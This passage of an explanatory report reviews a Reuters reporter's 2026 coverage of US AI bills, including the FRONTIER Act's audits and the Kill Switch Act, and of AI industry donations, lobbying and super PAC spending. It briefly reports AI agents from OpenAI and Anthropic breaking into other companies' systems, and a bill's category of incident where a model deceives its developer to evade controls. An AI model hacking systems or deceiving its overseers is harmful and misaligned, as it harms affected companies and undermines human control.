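Rozen did not report a second reason Lieu's office gave for the bill. The office said the Commerce Department had already "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. On this account, the government had to rely on a law written for another purpose, which is a better argument for new shutdown powers than the OpenAI case. OpenAI said it had detected and contained the activity itself, so the duty to report incidents seems more relevant there.

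The second proposal was a bill from six House members of both parties. Rozen, who had a copy, reported that it would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors and create a new position to oversee AI security.

She did not name the bill, but the details match the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced that day. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explained that the bill turned one part of the June draft into legislation. Her June story had left out the audits, and her July story included them without saying where they came from. She correctly wrote that the lawmakers had proposed the bill "days after" OpenAI's disclosure, but the audits were not a response to it. Obernolte and Trahan had published their first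 version of the audit proposal seven weeks earlier.

They had changed the audit rules considerably since then, as the text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), makes clear:

| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need a government-licensed auditor | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
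| Developers that need a yearly audit without a licensed auditor | None | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Official in charge | Director of CAISI | New under secretary of commerce for AI security |

Rozen's description of the auditors therefore fits only the largest companies. Others could hire any competent third party, as long as neither had a financial interest in the other. The term "security audits" is also a little narrow, because the licensed auditors would judge a company's whole approach to catastrophic risk, and the yearly audits would check whether it was following its own published plan. The bill also added a new kind of critical incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

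The dispute over state laws continued with the new bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promised a uniform national standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, one supporter asked Congress not to override state laws until the federal replacements were ready. Waiting would have closed the gap of up to a year in the June draft. Rozen's July story does not mention state laws.

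The third proposal, from Senator Mark Warner, would make NSA testing compulsory rather than voluntary. Reuters quoted his statement that the OpenAI incident was "precisely why we need secure testing". Rozen did not report whether the agency could block the release of a model that failed, which would make the plan a licensing system rather than just a compulsory test.

### Where the bills stood in December

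None of these proposals was known to have become law by early December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed no further action in September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17.

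Lieu said in an August CNBC interview that Congress needed to get the Kill Switch Act "across the finish line this year", according to his office's website. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, described three major plans for regulating frontier AI, which did not include Lieu's bill or Warner's proposal.

One of the three was Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but it would not set binding federal safety standards. It would also leave stronger state laws in force. Six months earlier, in June, Rozen had reported on a draft that Trahan co-wrote to stop states from regulating how companies build AI.

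## What has she reported about the AI industry's money and access in Washington?

On August 6, 2026, Rozen and Alexandra Alper reported that Democrats and conservative supporters of Trump were blaming his ties to the technology industry for his administration's limited response to AI models breaking into other companies' systems. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, and Anthropic models had hacked into three companies. Trump had said he was considering controls, and the White House said it was following events.

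Rozen wrote about the industry's money at least twice more in 2026. In February she covered Anthropic's donation to a group that supports AI regulation, and in May she covered Meta and Google's funding of children's organizations.

### Four critics

Bannon told Reuters there was "too cozy a relationship between the companies and the staff" in the White House and, he thought, in the national security agencies. He said he opposed the administrative state but that AI needed at least a "rudimentary framework" of regulation. Kremer, who like Bannon had wanted mandatory tests in May, accused the industry of building "a moat around the White House."

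Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said Trump had been "AWOL" because he thought the billionaires who own AI companies were on his side. Wyden also accused Trump and his Republican allies of focusing on blocking state AI laws and removing the protections that companies like Anthropic had placed on the use of their models. Rozen and Alper explained that Anthropic's relationship with the government ruptured after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

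Representative Gregorio Casar, a Texas Democrat, connected money and policy most directly, writing on X that Trump "took millions from AI billionaires" and then set up a voluntary review "that no one has seen."

Rozen and Alper open the story by calling this "a rare show of bipartisanship", which is slightly generous. Wyden and Casar sit in Congress, but Bannon and Kremer hold no office, and the story includes no quotes from elected Republicans. Their later phrase, "a handful of voices across the political spectrum", is more accurate.

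### The donations

Technology companies and their executives had given over $300 million to support Trump's 2024 election effort and MAGA Inc, a super PAC aligned with him, according to the story. It names the largest donors and cites campaign finance records for most of the sums:

| Donor | Amount | Recipient or purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Over $250 million | Helping Trump win | 2024 election |
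| OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | $25 million combined | MAGA Inc | 2025 |
| Venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $12 million combined | MAGA Inc | Since Trump's second inauguration |
| Google investor Asha Jadeja | At least $5 million | MAGA Inc | 2025 |
| Elon Musk | At least $5 million | MAGA Inc | 2025 |
| Blackstone chief executive Stephen Schwarzman | At least $5 million | MAGA Inc | 2025 |

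These sums add up to slightly over $300 million, so they seem to make up almost all of the total. Musk gave more than four-fifths of it. The other donors in the table gave about $47 million, including money from Schwarzman, whose firm invests in AI infrastructure but is better known for finance.

Rozen and Alper do not point out how much of the money came from Musk, which matters for the critics' argument because his AI business competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. He may well have wanted to avoid new rules for his own models, but he had no obvious reason to pay for leniency toward his rivals.

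The Brockmans' gift fits the accusation better, because Greg Brockman runs OpenAI with Sam Altman and OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. But the couple gave the money more than six months before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so it may have bought general goodwill but can't have been payment for a soft response to something that hadn't happened yet.

Casar's claim that Trump "took" the money is also loose. The 2025 gifts in the story went to MAGA Inc rather than to Trump.

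### The appointments

Trump also brought people from the industry into government, including Musk, the venture capitalist Sacks, Sriram Krishnan from Andreessen Horowitz, and Kratsios from Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. By August, only Kratsios of the four was still in the administration, though Sacks continued to advise the White House from outside.

The best public evidence that this access affected a decision is Axios' report that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg spoke with Trump shortly before he postponed his testing order in May. The August story leaves out this episode, which would have given readers a specific decision to consider. The evidence is limited, though, because Musk denied pushing for the delay and Trump soon signed a similar order.

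Sacks has argued that the president should take a hands-off approach because rules would slow American companies in their race against Chinese competitors. If Trump agrees, that could explain the limited response even if donations had no influence. Trump himself cited the lead over China when he postponed the order. Critics could answer that he heard this argument so often because he had surrounded himself with people from the industry. Donation records can't show whether money influenced the response, because donors often give to politicians who already agree with them.

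Anthropic's treatment complicates the critics' argument. The company had fallen out with the administration, yet Reuters described the response to its models' break-ins as limited too. Lieu's office had said in July that the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. If so, the administration was sometimes willing to act against a developer, and poor relations with Anthropic may have made it more willing. That would support a narrower complaint about favoritism, not inaction.

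Rozen and Alper attribute the claim about Trump's motives to the critics, but the phrase "limited response" is their own. The story doesn't mention that officials had met developers two days earlier to discuss the voluntary tests, a meeting Rozen had reported in advance. The phrase is still defensible, because the administration had begun planning those tests before OpenAI's disclosure and developers could decline them.

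The story includes no reply from anyone the critics accused. The White House, OpenAI, the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Jadeja, Musk, Schwarzman, Blackstone, Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios did not respond to Reuters, and Anthropic's spokesperson declined to comment. The story's only argument for the administration's approach is therefore a one-sentence summary of Sacks's views. The Jerusalem Post printed nearly the same text, including the figures, without the reporters' names.

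### Anthropic's $20 million

The August story covers money that went to Trump's side but not the industry's spending in favor of stricter rules. Rozen had covered that spending on February 12, when she reported in a short story credited to her alone that Anthropic was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes federal efforts to quash state AI laws. Two former members of Congress had started it to counter Leading the Future, a group backed by Brockman and Andreessen that generally opposes strict AI regulation.

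She wrote in her first sentence that Anthropic would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates" who favor regulation, and attributed this to a company statement that does not contain that claim. In the statement, Anthropic (2026) described Public First Action as a nonprofit that would support public education about AI, promote safeguards, and work with people from both parties who shared its priorities.

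The opening of Rozen's February story was wrong about what Anthropic's money could pay for. When Anthropic gave the group a second $20 million in July, it said that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). A group can support candidates with one donor's money and run educational campaigns with another's. Rozen had some reason for her wording, since the group was backing candidates, including Senator Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. Anthropic also had not spelled out the restriction in the statement she was summarizing.

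Even with the restriction, the gifts can still affect elections, because they can cover a group's other costs and leave more of its unrestricted money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the related Public First super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

Rozen's fundraising figure for Leading the Future also calls for caution. A spokesperson told her the group had raised $125 million since August 2025. Four months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR story, put the amount at more than $75 million. The higher figure may include pledges or money held by related organizations, but neither story explains the difference.

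### Two networks in the midterms

Both networks have separate super PACs for supporting Democrats and Republicans. Like Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, they build up a large fund, spend it against candidates who want rules the networks oppose, and reward friendly candidates in both parties. Spending in one race can influence politicians elsewhere. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the spending, told NPR that one purpose was to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on AI regulation.

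The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. An early ad against him warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", the same complaint supporters of preemption make in Congress.

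Public First spent about $15 million to help Bores, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost even though Public First, which wanted stricter rules, spent nearly twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for light regulation.

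Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million in spending by the two networks on all the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, a caution that Sledge's sources linked to public anger over data centers and jobs.

Most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost in November. Leading the Future's affiliates had spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, who also lost. Stan reported that Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

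Super PAC accounts show only part of the money on the side of stricter rules. At the end of June, Leading the Future had $31.5 million in the bank and the main Public First super PAC had about $494,000. But the nonprofit connected to Public First had just announced that it had raised more than $80 million in total, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It had passed nearly $10 million to the super PAC for Democrats that spring. Some of the rest, including Anthropic's February gift, could not be spent on elections.

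Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates combined funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and major individual donors at over $180 million for industry-linked super PACs and nonprofits that do not reveal their donors. The total gives a sense of how much a small group of people can spend on politics, but it is a poor guide to which policy the money supports, because some of these donors are paying to defeat the others' candidates.

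### Lobbying

None of Rozen's known AI stories is mainly about lobbying disclosures, in which companies report how much they spend to influence Congress and federal agencies. Such lobbying is a more routine form of access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc was more than three times that total.

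Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", but that is untrue of election spending and doubtful for lobbying. Michigan Public, citing figures from the nonprofit Issue One, reported that Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.02 million. Anthropic supports stricter rules for frontier models, although some of its lobbying may concern other matters, such as contracts and export controls.

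### Meta, Google and children's groups

On May 14, Rozen reported on a less direct form of influence by social media companies. KSL's copy of the Reuters article, *Meta and Google fund US kids' groups*, has her name at the end, and she announced the story on Bluesky that day. Google had sponsored Sesame Street, Highlights magazine and the Girl Scouts to teach children to use technology in moderation, and Meta had sponsored the Girl Scouts for the same purpose. Google paid Highlights at least $5 million. Critics said the companies were borrowing the reputation of trusted institutions while designing apps that children found hard to put down.

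Reuters reviewed thousands of pages of company documents made public by lawsuits. In a 2018 draft, Meta researchers suggested an alliance with an outside group that could "vouch for" the company's approach to claims that its products were addictive. The draft is closer to evidence of motive than anything in the August story, but Meta said it never acted on the idea. Google rejected the criticism, and Sesame Workshop said Google had no control over its materials. In her Bluesky post, Rozen wrote that the companies had turned to these groups "to deflect scrutiny". That is a firmer claim than the article makes, because the interpretation there comes mainly from critics.
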